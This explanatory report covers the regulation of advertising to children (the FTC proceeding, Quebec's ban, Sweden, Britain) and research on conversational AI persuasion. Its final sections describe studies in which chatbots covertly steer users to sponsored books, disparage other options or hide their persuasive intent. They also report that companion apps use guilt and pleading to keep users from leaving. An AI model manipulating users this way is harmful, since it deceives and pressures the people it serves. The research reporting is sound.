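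Westen explains that the first ban rested on the idea of deception by omission. The FTC had earlier stopped advertisers from dressing actors as doctors, because viewers would assume that real doctors recommended the product. Similarly, a four-year-old who thinks Tony the Tiger is a friend giving advice does not know that he is selling cereal. The second ban needed a different argument, since most nine-year-olds know that commercials are meant to sell something. The staff argued that children that age still couldn't weigh the pleasure of a sweet against tooth decay years later.

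The FTC also called the advertising unfair. Foote and Mnookin's *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade* (1980) criticised the agency for relying mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, when deception was better established and had clearer limits. Unfairness was then a very broad idea. In 1972 the Supreme Court had approved criteria that included whether a practice offended public policy and whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous. The agency's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, thought that selling to small children easily fitted this idea of unfairness. He wrote in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Advertising Deregulation* (1982) that the law had historically shielded children from "hard-sell commercial persuasion".

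Companies, broadcasters, academics and members of the public sent in more than 60,000 pages of comments, and hearings in San Francisco and Washington produced another 6,000 pages of transcripts.

### The "national nanny"

*The Washington Post* attacked the plan in an editorial on 1 March 1978, before the formal notice appeared. The editorial called it "a preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny", and argued that it was not the government's role to protect children from their parents' weaknesses or parents from their children's wailing.

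Pertschuk (1981) admits in *Stoning the National Nanny* that he had expected the proceeding to be fairly safe politically, because he thought few members of Congress would side with junk food advertisers against the American family. But the editorial came from a liberal newspaper that usually supported the agency, and it let the advertisers present themselves as the family's defenders.

The industries opposed to the rule raised $16 million, about a quarter of the FTC's budget. Their coordinator told Pertschuk he was about to meet representatives of 32 companies and associations. Westen recalls that even cigarette makers joined in, because they expected to be next.

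Pertschuk also gave his opponents a way to challenge him by saying publicly that children's advertising was "inherently unfair" when he would have to decide whether it was. Advertisers sued, and a federal judge disqualified him for bias. An appeals court reversed that decision in December 1979, ruling that only an unalterably closed mind disqualifies an official from making rules, but Pertschuk then withdrew from the proceeding anyway.

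Children's advertising was only one of many complaints about the FTC. Funeral directors, insurers and used-car dealers were also lobbying Congress for relief from its rules and investigations. But in *The Wages of Zealotry*, a critical article from early 1980, Gellhorn observed that virtually every critic cited the children's proposal. He doubted that the agency's other actions alone would have started an all-out war.

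Congress held back the agency's funding while debating a bill to limit the agency's powers. On 24 April 1980, President Carter told the negotiators which provisions he would veto, and they agreed that the proceeding on children's advertising could continue only on the grounds that the advertising was deceptive. Senator Robert Packwood protested that companies could now aim any alluring advertisement at children as long as nobody could prove it false.

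The FTC ran out of money a few days later and closed for one day. Bangor Daily News' *Meet the man who paved the way for government shutdowns* (2019) recounts that 11 investigators going through oil company documents in Texas had to go home, and that the machines the agency used to test some 500 cigarettes a day stood idle. Beales presents the closure as a sign of how angry Congress was, but timing also mattered, since the same dispute would probably not have closed the agency a month earlier. According to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025), the FTC was the first agency to close under the Attorney General's opinion of 25 April, which advised that agencies generally could not keep employees at work without an appropriation.

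### The limit on unfairness rules

The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 removed the agency's power to adopt a rule on unfairness grounds in the children's advertising proceeding "or in any substantially similar proceeding". This limit is still in force, but it does not prevent a rule based on deception or an unfairness case against a particular company. The FTC could therefore pursue the pay-per-call lines in the 1990s through unfairness cases against particular companies. The later rule on those lines was based on a separate Act of Congress.

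The FTC also narrowed the meaning of unfairness. In December 1980 it told Congress that it would rely mainly on the injury test it went on to use against the pay-per-call lines. Congress later wrote this test into law and added that public policy could not be the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. The FTC could once have argued that exploiting a small child's trust was unfair simply because it was unscrupulous, but now it also has to show a substantial injury, such as an unexpected telephone bill.

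### Why the staff found no workable ban

In its final report of March 1981, the staff still concluded that young children are vulnerable, because those aged six and under trust commercials indiscriminately and do not understand that advertising is biased. The staff rejected warnings and other information as a remedy, because a child who cannot understand an advertisement is unlikely to understand a notice about it. That left only a ban, and the staff had to decide which programmes it would cover.

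They tried defining these by the share of the audience aged two to six:

| Share of young children that triggers the ban | Network programmes covered |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 (*Captain Kangaroo*) |
| 30% | 1 (*Captain Kangaroo*) |
| 20% | 24, mostly on weekend mornings |

A ban with either of the higher triggers would have had almost no effect. The 20% trigger covered more programmes, but only 13% of young children's viewing took place on weekend mornings. Westen says that preschoolers watched about 33 hours of television a week, so that was roughly four hours, and most of the other 29 would have kept their commercials. In a programme that only just reached the trigger, 80% of the viewers would have been over six, and the ban would have stopped advertising to them because of a weakness that only the youngest fifth had.

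The 13% figure may understate what the ban would have achieved. It is a share of all the time young children spent watching television, including programmes with commercials for washing powder and cars. If toy and cereal commercials were concentrated on weekend mornings, the ban would have removed more than 13% of the advertising aimed at children.

The shares of the audience were so low partly because the ban was meant to protect children who could not understand advertising, so the staff could count only those too young to understand it. Quebec's consumer office could count viewers aged 2 to 11, who made up more of the audience for a cartoon.

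The staff also considered defining the ban by the content of the advertisement or programme, but the same content appealed to younger and older children. This was less of a problem in Quebec, where the law protected ten-year-olds as well as five-year-olds. Westen adds that nobody knew how to define an advertisement "aimed at" young children, or whether to judge it by the advertiser's intent or by the advertisement's effect. Popularity with young children was a poor test too, because their favourite programme was the adult comedy *I Love Lucy*.

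Any effective ban would also have taken money from the programmes that were best at attracting young children. Gellhorn put the advertising revenue from children's programming at more than $600 million a year. Westen privately thought that the Federal Communications Commission could require networks to show children's programmes without advertising, but the FTC had no power to order this.

The proposals on sugary food failed for other reasons. How much a food damages children's teeth depends on how often they eat it and how long it sticks, as well as its sugar content. A ban based on harm might have stopped advertisements for raisins but allowed those for fizzy drinks. The staff found no sufficiently accepted way to measure the risk from each food, and little evidence that television advertising made children eat more sugary food. Westen also concedes that the staff could not show that soft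 drink commercials shaped children's long-term attitudes to nutrition, so they had no basis for requiring health messages.

The staff recommended ending the proceeding, and the FTC did so that autumn.

### What the First Amendment allows

A ban would also have had to survive a challenge under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, which chatbot companies have since invoked. The Supreme Court had extended some protection to advertising in 1976, when it struck down a Virginia ban on advertising prescription drug prices. The FTC staff did not consider this protection an obstacle in 1978.

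The court set out a stricter test in 1980, in *Central Hudson*, which concerned a New York ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. Under this test, a government may ban commercial speech that is more likely to deceive people than to inform them, or that relates to illegal activity. To restrict any other commercial speech, it must show three things:

- It has a substantial interest in doing so.
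- The restriction directly advances that interest.
- A more limited restriction would not serve the interest as well.

Westen argues that the First Amendment does not protect deceptive speech, and that a commercial deceives a child who does not know what it is. This is convincing for four-year-olds, but the same commercial may not deceive a ten-year-old or an adult, so the government would probably have to justify keeping it from them under the rest of the test. The audience figures would weaken that justification. The ban would have covered only a small part of young children's viewing, which makes it hard to say that it would have directly advanced the government's aim, and most of the people it affected would not have needed protection. No court decided the point, because the FTC never adopted the rule.

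The Supreme Court came closest to ruling on a ban on advertising to children in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* in 2001. Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. Shops within that distance could not place tobacco advertisements less than five feet from the floor, where small children would see them. Federal law overrode the state's advertising rules for cigarettes, so the free speech ruling on those rules concerned cigars and smokeless tobacco.

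The court accepted that preventing under-age tobacco use was a compelling aim and that the outdoor ban advanced it. It still struck it down because the state had not shown that the ban restricted no more speech than necessary. Adults may legally buy tobacco, and companies have an interest in telling them about it. The court expected the state to weigh the burden on adults carefully, though it did not require the least restrictive rule possible. The height rule failed more completely, since it neither advanced the aim nor fitted it reasonably.

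Later rulings gave advertisers more protection. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the court struck down a ban on advertising drugs that pharmacists mix for individual patients, because the government had not shown that it needed to restrict speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it applied heightened scrutiny to a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of prescription records for marketing. The same year, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and confirmed that children have free speech rights. That case was not about advertising, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that a government may freely decide what children see.

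These rulings leave some room for a rule that covers only young children, or only messages that deceive them. A broad ban like Quebec's would be much harder to defend in the United States than it was in Canada, where most of the judges deferred to the legislature's judgement about whom to protect.

### Overreach or lobbying?

Howard Beales blamed the failure on overreach. He did not think lobbying alone could explain a reaction so strong that even *The Washington Post* joined in. Beales had studied children's exposure to advertising on local stations for the original proceeding. When he made this argument in 2004, he was head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau and was opposing a new proposal, made in response to obesity, to ban food advertising to children.

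Beales distinguished the proposed ban from the FTC's more successful work. The agency had acted against commercials that faked what a toy could do, telephone lines that ran up charges on parents' bills, and websites that collected children's details without parental consent. Parents could not easily prevent any of these, but they could turn off the television or refuse to buy a cereal. It had also become easier to find children something to watch without commercials, since more than 90% of American households had a video recorder by 2003, up from 1% in 1980.

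Westen replied that this kind of argument treats deceiving a child as acceptable as long as she has a parent. He also asked why companies spent $15 billion a year advertising to children if parents made the decisions. The spending suggests that children influence what families buy, but not that parents are unable to refuse. His first point is stronger, because if deceiving a four-year-old is wrong in itself, it is still wrong when her mother refuses to buy the cereal.

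Westen thinks the FTC ended the proceeding "primarily for political reasons", though he admits that the staff had not solved the practical problems. Ronald Reagan had won the presidency by then, and the rule no longer had enough votes at the agency. Pertschuk wrote that it was unsurprising that the staff found substantial evidence of deception but no feasible remedy, since the agency would inevitably reflect the will of Congress.

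In *Three Rules and a Constitution*, MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz defend the staff by comparing the two reports. In 1978 the staff called advertising to children unconscionable, blamed it for family conflict, and thought the FTC could draw a reasonable, if imperfect, line between audiences. By 1981 they had dropped the first two claims and rejected the third after a detailed review of the evidence. MacLeod and colleagues accept that political pressure motivated the review, but point out that the final report never gives politics as a reason. That omission is weak evidence, because staff who had given in to pressure would be unlikely to say so in their report.

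The audience problem was real, not an excuse invented in 1981. Within weeks of the proposal, and two years before Congress passed its limit, *The FTC and Children's Advertising* had pointed out that young children rarely, if ever, formed the majority of a programme's audience. But politics explains better than the audience problem why the agency gave up the milder measures along with the bans.

Westen thought the FTC should have proposed its remedies one at a time, because proposing them together united the cereal, sugar, candy, toy and broadcasting industries against it. The funeral rule supports his view. The House of Representatives had voted by about two to one to stop that rule, yet the FTC issued it in 1982. Pertschuk thought the rule survived because it required only that funeral directors give customers basic price information, older people strongly supported it, and its opponents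 were a small industry with few allies.

Westen described the 1981 report as a message in a bottle to future campaigners. In 1989, the Supreme Court of Canada relied on the report to uphold Quebec's ban.

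## How were the bans enforced, and did they work?

Quebec has enforced its ban since 1980, but the Federal Trade Commission never adopted one. Quebec's ban has cleared French-language television of much of the advertising designed for children. It has been less effective against advertising that children see alongside adults or that comes from outside Quebec.

### How Quebec applies the law

The Office de la protection du consommateur, the province's consumer office, acts on complaints from consumers and associations and can also open cases itself. Its 2025 brief describes escalating responses. The office may first send a reminder of the law and ask how the company will comply. A formal notice of non-compliance warns of prosecution and stays on a public register for three years. The office's president can also accept a voluntary undertaking, impose an administrative penalty or ask a court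 for an injunction. A company that breaks its undertaking commits an offence.

The office's guide for advertisers, *Publicité destinée aux enfants de moins de 13 ans* (2012), explains how to weigh the product, the presentation and the placement together. It sorts products into those meant for children, such as toys and sweets, those with a marked appeal to children, such as fast food and games consoles, and those with no particular appeal, such as cleaning products. Presentation covers things like childish language, magic, talking animals and catchy songs. For television, the office measures placement mainly by children's share of the audience:

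| Children's share of the audience | Product meant for children | Product with marked appeal to children | Product with no particular appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 15% | Banned | Allowed if the design does not appeal to children | Allowed if the design does not appeal to children |
| 15% or less | Allowed if the design does not appeal to children | Allowed if the design does not appeal to children | Allowed |

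A company can therefore advertise a doll during an evening drama that few children watch, as long as the commercial addresses parents in a sober tone. If the commercial shows the doll singing and flying, it is illegal even during that drama. The 15% threshold is also flexible, and according to the guide, 10% may be enough to trigger the restrictions for a very popular programme, since a tenth of a large audience is still a lot of children.

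### Muffins, cereal and fines

Larose (2013), in *Why Lucky Charms wasn't so lucky*, describes several cases that ended in guilty pleas. Saputo, a food company, and its advertising agency promoted a muffin called Igor on a website for children. They also prepared bags for daycare centres, filled with the muffin, stickers and a children's book about Igor. The bags were labelled for parents, but under Quebec's law they still counted as advertising to children.

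General Mills pleaded guilty over a website that promoted Lucky Charms cereal with games and short cartoons about its leprechaun. McDonald's pleaded guilty to advertising Chicken McNuggets during a popular programme that many young children watched, and Maple Leaf Foods to running a hot dog commercial on a cartoon channel at 4:30 p.m.

At the time, a company could be fined between $2,000 and $100,000 for each offence, and double that for a repeat offence, which are small sums for a large food company. *Advertising expenditures on child-targeted food and beverage products in two policy environments* (Potvin Kent, Pauzé and colleagues, 2023) estimates that companies spent $57.2 million on advertising such products in Canada in 2019. Quebec raised its penalties in January 2025. The maximum for a company is now $175,000 or, in certain situations, 5% of its worldwide turnover, which would be significant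 even for a multinational.

Bad publicity sometimes stopped marketing to children without a fine. Rivard and LeBlanc, in *Advertising to kids in Quebec no picnic*, describe how Campbell Soup and Kellogg ran programmes in Quebec schools that asked pupils to bring in barcodes from the companies' packaging. A separate education law forbids commercial solicitation in schools. Both companies dropped the programmes under pressure from parents and the media.

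### Two natural experiments

In *A Quasi-Experiment Assessing the Effectiveness of TV Advertising Directed to Children* (1990), the marketing researcher Marvin Goldberg compared English-speaking and French-speaking children in Montreal. Quebec could not remove commercials from American channels, which the English-speaking children watched much more, so the two groups saw different amounts of advertising under the same law. Goldberg asked children aged 9 to 12 which toys they recognised and which cereals they had at home. The English-speaking children recognised more toys and reported more children's cereals. In both groups, children who watched more American children's television also tended to have more of these cereals at home.

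The pattern within each group matters because French- and English-speaking families may eat different breakfasts. It still doesn't prove that the commercials were responsible, since parents who allow more American television may also be more willing to buy sugary cereal, and Goldberg had no measurements from before the ban. He also asked which cereals families had at home, not what the children ate. *Marketing to Children Ban Lessons Learned from Quebec's Experience* (2013), a set of public health slides, therefore goes further than his data when it claims that children affected by the ban consume less sugary cereal.

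Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis studied fast-food purchases in *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children* (2011), using surveys of household spending from 1984 to 1992. They expected the ban to affect French-speaking families with children in Quebec most. But these families might also have bought less fast food than others because they had children, spoke French or lived in Quebec. Dhar and Baylis therefore compared households with and without children, French- and English-speaking households, and households in Quebec and Ontario, all at the same time. They attributed to the ban only the difference that none of these three factors could explain alone.

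Quebec's ban made a family an estimated 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week. Families that did buy it spent about as much as before. Across the province, spending on fast food fell by an estimated US$88 million a year.

This design rules out more alternative explanations than Goldberg's, but it also lacks a measurement from before 1980, so something else peculiar to French-speaking families with children in Quebec could have produced the same result. The surveys also predate online advertising. Dhar and Baylis concluded that a ban can work if media markets do not overlap, which is now much harder to achieve.

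Both studies measure the ban by what families had or bought, which suits a law meant to improve children's diets. If the aim is to stop companies from manipulating children, a more important measure is how much advertising designed for children they still see.

### What Quebec's children still see

Potvin Kent, Soares Guimaraes and colleagues (2023), in *Broadcast Television Is Not Dead*, used audience data for the whole of 2019 to estimate how many food and drink advertisements children aged 2 to 11 saw on television:

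| Advertisements seen per child in 2019 | Toronto | Montreal, English | Montreal, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ten stations most popular with children | 1,486 | 1,368 | 1,620 |
| Of these, with characters that appeal to children | 392 | 423 | 191 |
| On stations for children and teenagers | 418 | 426 | 87 |

French-speaking children saw the most food advertising overall, but less than half as much of it featured characters that appeal to children. They also saw far less food advertising on children's and teenagers' stations, partly because there were only two of these in French and five in English, but the average per station was also about half as high. One would expect this from a law that restricts advertising aimed at children but lets them see a pizza commercial aimed at adults.

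English-speaking children in Montreal saw about as many advertisements on children's stations as those in Toronto, because they watched the same channels. Although the ban legally covers them, it apparently did little to reduce the television advertising they saw. These estimates are rough because they come from panels of 86 to 175 children in each market, and the researchers could not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

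Potvin Kent, Pauzé and colleagues found that companies spent $9.40 per child in Quebec on advertising food products targeted at children, and $13.91 in the rest of Canada. They classified products rather than individual advertisements, so the figures include commercials for sweets that addressed parents.

Online, Vergeer, Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Examining differences in exposure to digital marketing of unhealthy foods*, compared children aged 10 to 12 with teenagers, whom the ban does not cover. In April 2023 they asked 968 young people in the two provinces how often they had seen food advertisements on their devices in the past week. The table gives the share who remembered at least one:

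| Advertised food | Ontario, 10–12 | Quebec, 10–12 | Ontario, 13–17 | Quebec, 13–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugary drinks | 79% | 53% | 72% | 61% |
| Sugary cereals | 67% | 43% | 57% | 46% |
| Fast food | 82% | 62% | 80% | 73% |

The gap between the provinces is wider among the younger children, which suggests that the ban works online, though Quebec's younger children also owned fewer devices and spent less time online. After adjusting for these and other differences, such as income, Vergeer and colleagues found that the odds of seeing sugary drink advertisements more often were 52% lower for children in Quebec than in Ontario. The odds were also lower for teenagers, by 42%, although the ban doesn't cover them.

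Most of that difference may therefore have little to do with the law. There may be less food advertising on the French-language internet, or companies that avoid advertising to eleven-year-olds in Quebec may also reach fewer fifteen-year-olds. On gaming, television and music platforms, children in Quebec were more likely than the province's teenagers to report advertising for unhealthy food. All these figures also depend on what children noticed and remembered, and children often fail to recognise advertising online.

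### How advertising gets round a ban

Sweden also had trouble with foreign channels. TV3 broadcast to Scandinavia by satellite from Britain, where advertising to children was legal. In 1993 it showed commercials for a children's magazine about dinosaurs, published by De Agostini. Each issue came with one part of a model dinosaur, so a child had to collect every issue to complete the model. Sweden's consumer ombudsman tried to stop the commercials, arguing that they were aimed at children under 12 and misled viewers about the full cost. A Swedish court referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

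The court ruled in *Konsumentombudsmannen v. De Agostini* in 1997 that Sweden could not apply its ban to broadcasts from another member state. Under European law, the country a channel broadcast from was responsible for supervising its advertising, including enforcing the rules that protected children. Sweden could still take action against De Agostini for misleading advertising, as long as it did not block the broadcast. It could also enforce the ban against TV4, a Swedish channel that had shown the same commercials. Advertisers could therefore legally reach Swedish children with commercials broadcast from London that channels based in Sweden were not allowed to show.

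Quebec's office has wider powers over foreign companies and can prosecute one that has a "real and substantial" connection with the province, for example because it showed an advertisement there. Getting evidence is the harder problem online. The office points out that two people looking at the same web page may see different advertisements, whereas people watching the same television programme generally see the same ones. An adult inspector may therefore never see the advertisement that an eight-year-old gets, and a foreign company may refuse to hand over its records.

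The law itself leaves other gaps. A cereal box in Quebec may show a world of elves and princesses, but it may not tell children to ask their mother to buy the cereal. It may also show a character from a children's programme, which an advertisement in a children's magazine generally may not. The rules on sponsorship are tighter. A sweet company that pays for a children's event may be named in plain text but may not display its logo or mascot.

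### Britain's food advertising rules

Since 5 January 2026, Britain has restricted the advertising of less healthy food and drink on television before 9 p.m. and in paid online ads at any hour. A product counts as less healthy if it belongs to one of 13 categories, such as crisps or breakfast cereals, and scores badly on a government nutrition formula. The rules exempt businesses with fewer than 250 employees, audio advertising such as radio ads, and what companies post on their own websites and social media accounts without paying for placement.

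The rules also exempt brand advertising, so a burger chain can show its name and logo at any hour if the advertisement does not identify a particular less healthy product. The government postponed the rules by three months to write this exemption into law. The exemption weakens the protection considerably, because a child who sees the logo may well think of the burger.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's self-regulator, handles complaints under the rules, and Ofcom can penalise a company that keeps breaking them. *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley's under new HFSS rules* (West, 2026) reported the outcome of six cases in July. The ASA banned an advertisement for M&M's because of one of the brand's characters (Bhowmik, 2026, *M&M's character infringes UK food advert rules*). These characters are sweets with arms and legs, so it is hard to show one without showing the product.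 In November the ASA banned advertisements by two chocolate makers, Lindt and Tony's Chocolonely (Bhowmik, 2026, *Lindt, Tony's Chocolonely fall foul of UK ad rules*).

In December the ASA ruled against Mars again, over a cashback offer for KIND snacks on Instagram. According to Business Quarter's *ASA ruling exposes interactive advertising risks* (2026), users saw the product only after interacting with the advertisement. Advertisers evidently cannot escape the rules by leaving the product off the first screen.

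These rulings show that the ASA enforces the rules, but not how often companies comply, since they cover only advertisements that came to its attention. Some advertisements also comply with the rules without serving their purpose. Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) examined the commercials shown before 9 p.m. during the final of *Britain's Got Talent*, a popular family programme. Six of the seven products it could identify and assess, including burgers and crisps, passed the current nutrition formula, which dates from 2004–05, but would probably fail the updated one. The alliance campaigns for tighter rules and chose a single programme, so this is only an example of what the current formula allows.

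### Industry codes

Companies usually report that they follow their own codes. In Canada outside Quebec, large food companies pledged from 2007 either not to advertise to children under 12 or to advertise only products that met the scheme's nutrition criteria. Ad Standards, which administers the scheme, reported high compliance in 2019. Potvin Kent, Soares Guimaraes and colleagues examined food advertisements from that year on children's and teenagers' stations in Toronto. Of those they could assess, 97% were unhealthy by Health Canada's proposed nutrition test.

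Both findings can be true because not every company joined the scheme, and its members could comply by following criteria more lenient than the government's. The share was the same on French-language children's stations in Montreal, so the 97% is weaker evidence for Quebec's ban than it looks. But children there saw far fewer of these advertisements.

Studies from other countries found similar gaps. Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein (2013) found that the industry reported very high adherence to voluntary codes, while independent studies still found a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food. In the United States, Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015) found no significant improvement in the food advertised to children on television between 2007, around the time the industry's pledges began, and 2013. About 80% of the advertisements in 2013 were for products in the least healthy of the study's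 three categories.

Codes can still be useful. In Canada, Ad Standards checks food advertisements before they run, so it can stop one before any child sees it, which a complaint can't do. But a code lasts only as long as the industry keeps it, and the industry may drop it for unrelated reasons, as American broadcasters did with their ban on host selling after the antitrust suit.

### What made a rule easier to enforce

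The easiest rules to enforce depended on facts that an outsider could check. The American fines over the Hot Wheels commercials, for example, depended only on what had aired and when. Checking compliance with Britain's 9 p.m. limit requires little more than the time an ad aired and the product's nutrition figures. Quebec's office has a harder task because it must judge whether a design, such as a cartoon rabbit, appeals to children, and two officials might disagree.

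Rules that are easy to check are often easy to evade. A burger chain can comply with the British rules by showing its logo instead of its food. Quebec's broader test let the office pursue Saputo over a bag labelled for parents, which a rule based only on audience figures or broadcasting hours would not have covered. A regulator could use a fixed limit for ordinary cases and a general test for attempts to evade it.

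The bans were also easier to enforce when the regulator had jurisdiction over someone responsible for the advertisement. Quebec can charge the manufacturer, the advertising agency and the broadcaster over the same commercial, so none of them can simply blame the others. Sweden could not use its ban against a commercial broadcast from London, even one plainly aimed at Swedish children.

Enforcement by complaint requires somebody to see the advertisement, recognise it and report it. Broadcasting made this fairly easy, because parents and campaigners could watch the same commercials as the children. If an advertisement appears only on one child's screen, that child may be the only witness and may not know it is an advertisement.

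## How strongly does conversational AI persuade, and do users notice?

Adults seldom notice when a chatbot steers them towards a product, even when the steering changes what most of them choose. Telling them they are talking to an AI doesn't make them harder to persuade, because they already know. In an experiment on political opinions, telling them the system's goal halved its persuasive effect, but a "Sponsored" label made little difference in an experiment on shopping. Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults. The experiments with children mostly involve robots, and measure whether children believe or copy them, not whether the children buy anything.

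### A chatbot that promotes books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so anyone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The sponsored books were on average no better than the rest.

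In the first experiment, some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, or a chatbot that was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A second experiment a few weeks later used two more versions of the persuasive chatbot. One came with a warning that it would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label next to it. The other was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade people.

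| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a very large one. The instruction worked about equally well with all five language models the researchers tried, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

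To calculate the detection score, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Those who said no scored zero. The persuasive chatbot's detection score was only 17.9%, mainly because just 22.3% of people reported noticing any bias or steering. On average, about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored.

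The score is harder to interpret for the group that was shown labels, because someone who read "Sponsored" and thought it normal might say that the chatbot was not biased, and so score zero. The 35.1% therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of people missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many saw them but did not connect them with how the chatbot argued.

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, and the standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise. They also recruited the two groups weeks apart instead of assigning people at random. The warning and labels may therefore help a little, but the share choosing a sponsored book remained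 far above the 20% expected by chance.

One reason may be that much of the persuasion concerned the unsponsored books. The models praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but they also attached caveats to unsponsored ones or described them in a flat sentence or two. These two tactics predicted that a user would choose a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. For example, a chatbot asked for a thriller might spend a paragraph on the twists in a sponsored one, then mention an unsponsored one that "some readers find slow". The label on the sponsored book does not warn the reader about the remark on the other. This evidence is only correlational, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

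Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, which the researchers take as evidence that the chatbot had created real conviction. This evidence is weak, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. They cannot have cared much which book they got, and they might have been harder to steer if they had been spending their own money on a larger purchase, such as a bicycle. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by about one in the search group.

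People may be equally unaware of influence on their moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements did shift them, but the 53 participants found it no more convincing than a control chatbot and liked both about the same. The researchers concluded that people were unaware of the influence, though similar ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

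### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

An identity disclosure is a notice that the user is talking to an AI system. An intent disclosure is a notice of what the system is trying to get the user to think or do, and on whose behalf. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two in late July 2026, the week before a European requirement for identity disclosures took effect.

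In one experiment, 1,500 British adults rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a short chat with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was doing so. All participants knew the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy. A third learned nothing more. Another third saw a card and a banner with an "AI-generated" label. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

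Support rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 with the identity disclosure. The researchers could rule out an effect of the identity disclosure larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People could hardly have learned anything new from the disclosure, since at least 98% of each group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

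With the intent disclosure, support rose by only 6.3 points. People in this group were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they argued back more. They also rated the chatbot as colder and favoured tougher penalties for the campaign. They wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure, so the smaller rise wasn't simply due to leaving early. Some of the difference may still come from how people answered the questions, because people who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their minds may not want to admit that it did.

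The chatbot still shifted opinions by six points among people who had read its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect of such notices could wear off as people get used to them, and that their accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that writes them.

### Why disclosure worked for politics but hardly for books

Even if the labels in the shopping experiment cut sponsored choices by 12 points, they removed less than a third of the chatbot's effect, whereas the intent disclosure in the policy discussions removed half. The most obvious explanation is that the notices told people different things. Shoppers learned which books the chatbot would promote, while people discussing policy read the chatbot's instructions and so knew what it would argue and how.

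The topic probably mattered too. People talking to a political campaign usually have an opinion to defend, and may resent a campaign that hides its aims. Shoppers are used to promotion and have little reason to refuse a sponsored thriller that sounds good. This fits the research on ordinary advertising, where labels helped teenagers recognise a sponsored post but didn't make them want the product less.

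The two experiments also used different measures: one used a slider and the other recorded which book a shopper chose. A person can move a slider back by a few points, but a shopper who becomes slightly less enthusiastic about a book will often still choose it.

The researchers tested the position, the method and the instruction to conceal together, so it is also unclear which part of the intent disclosure worked. The instruction to conceal may have put people off more than the other parts did. If so, a company that openly told its chatbot to recommend a brand of trainers could disclose everything and lose few sales. Neither team tried the other's notice, so we don't know how shoppers would have reacted to reading the chatbot's instructions.

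### Companion apps and goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this.

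The audit does not show that the companies intended this. On some of these apps, users write the characters, and a model can learn such behavior in training without anyone designing it to.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short goodbye exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

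| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say first | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
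| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did, but enjoyment wasn't the reason. The promise of one more thing made people curious, and the other replies worked partly by making them angry enough to answer. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite about it, even when the chatbot had just pretended to grab them.

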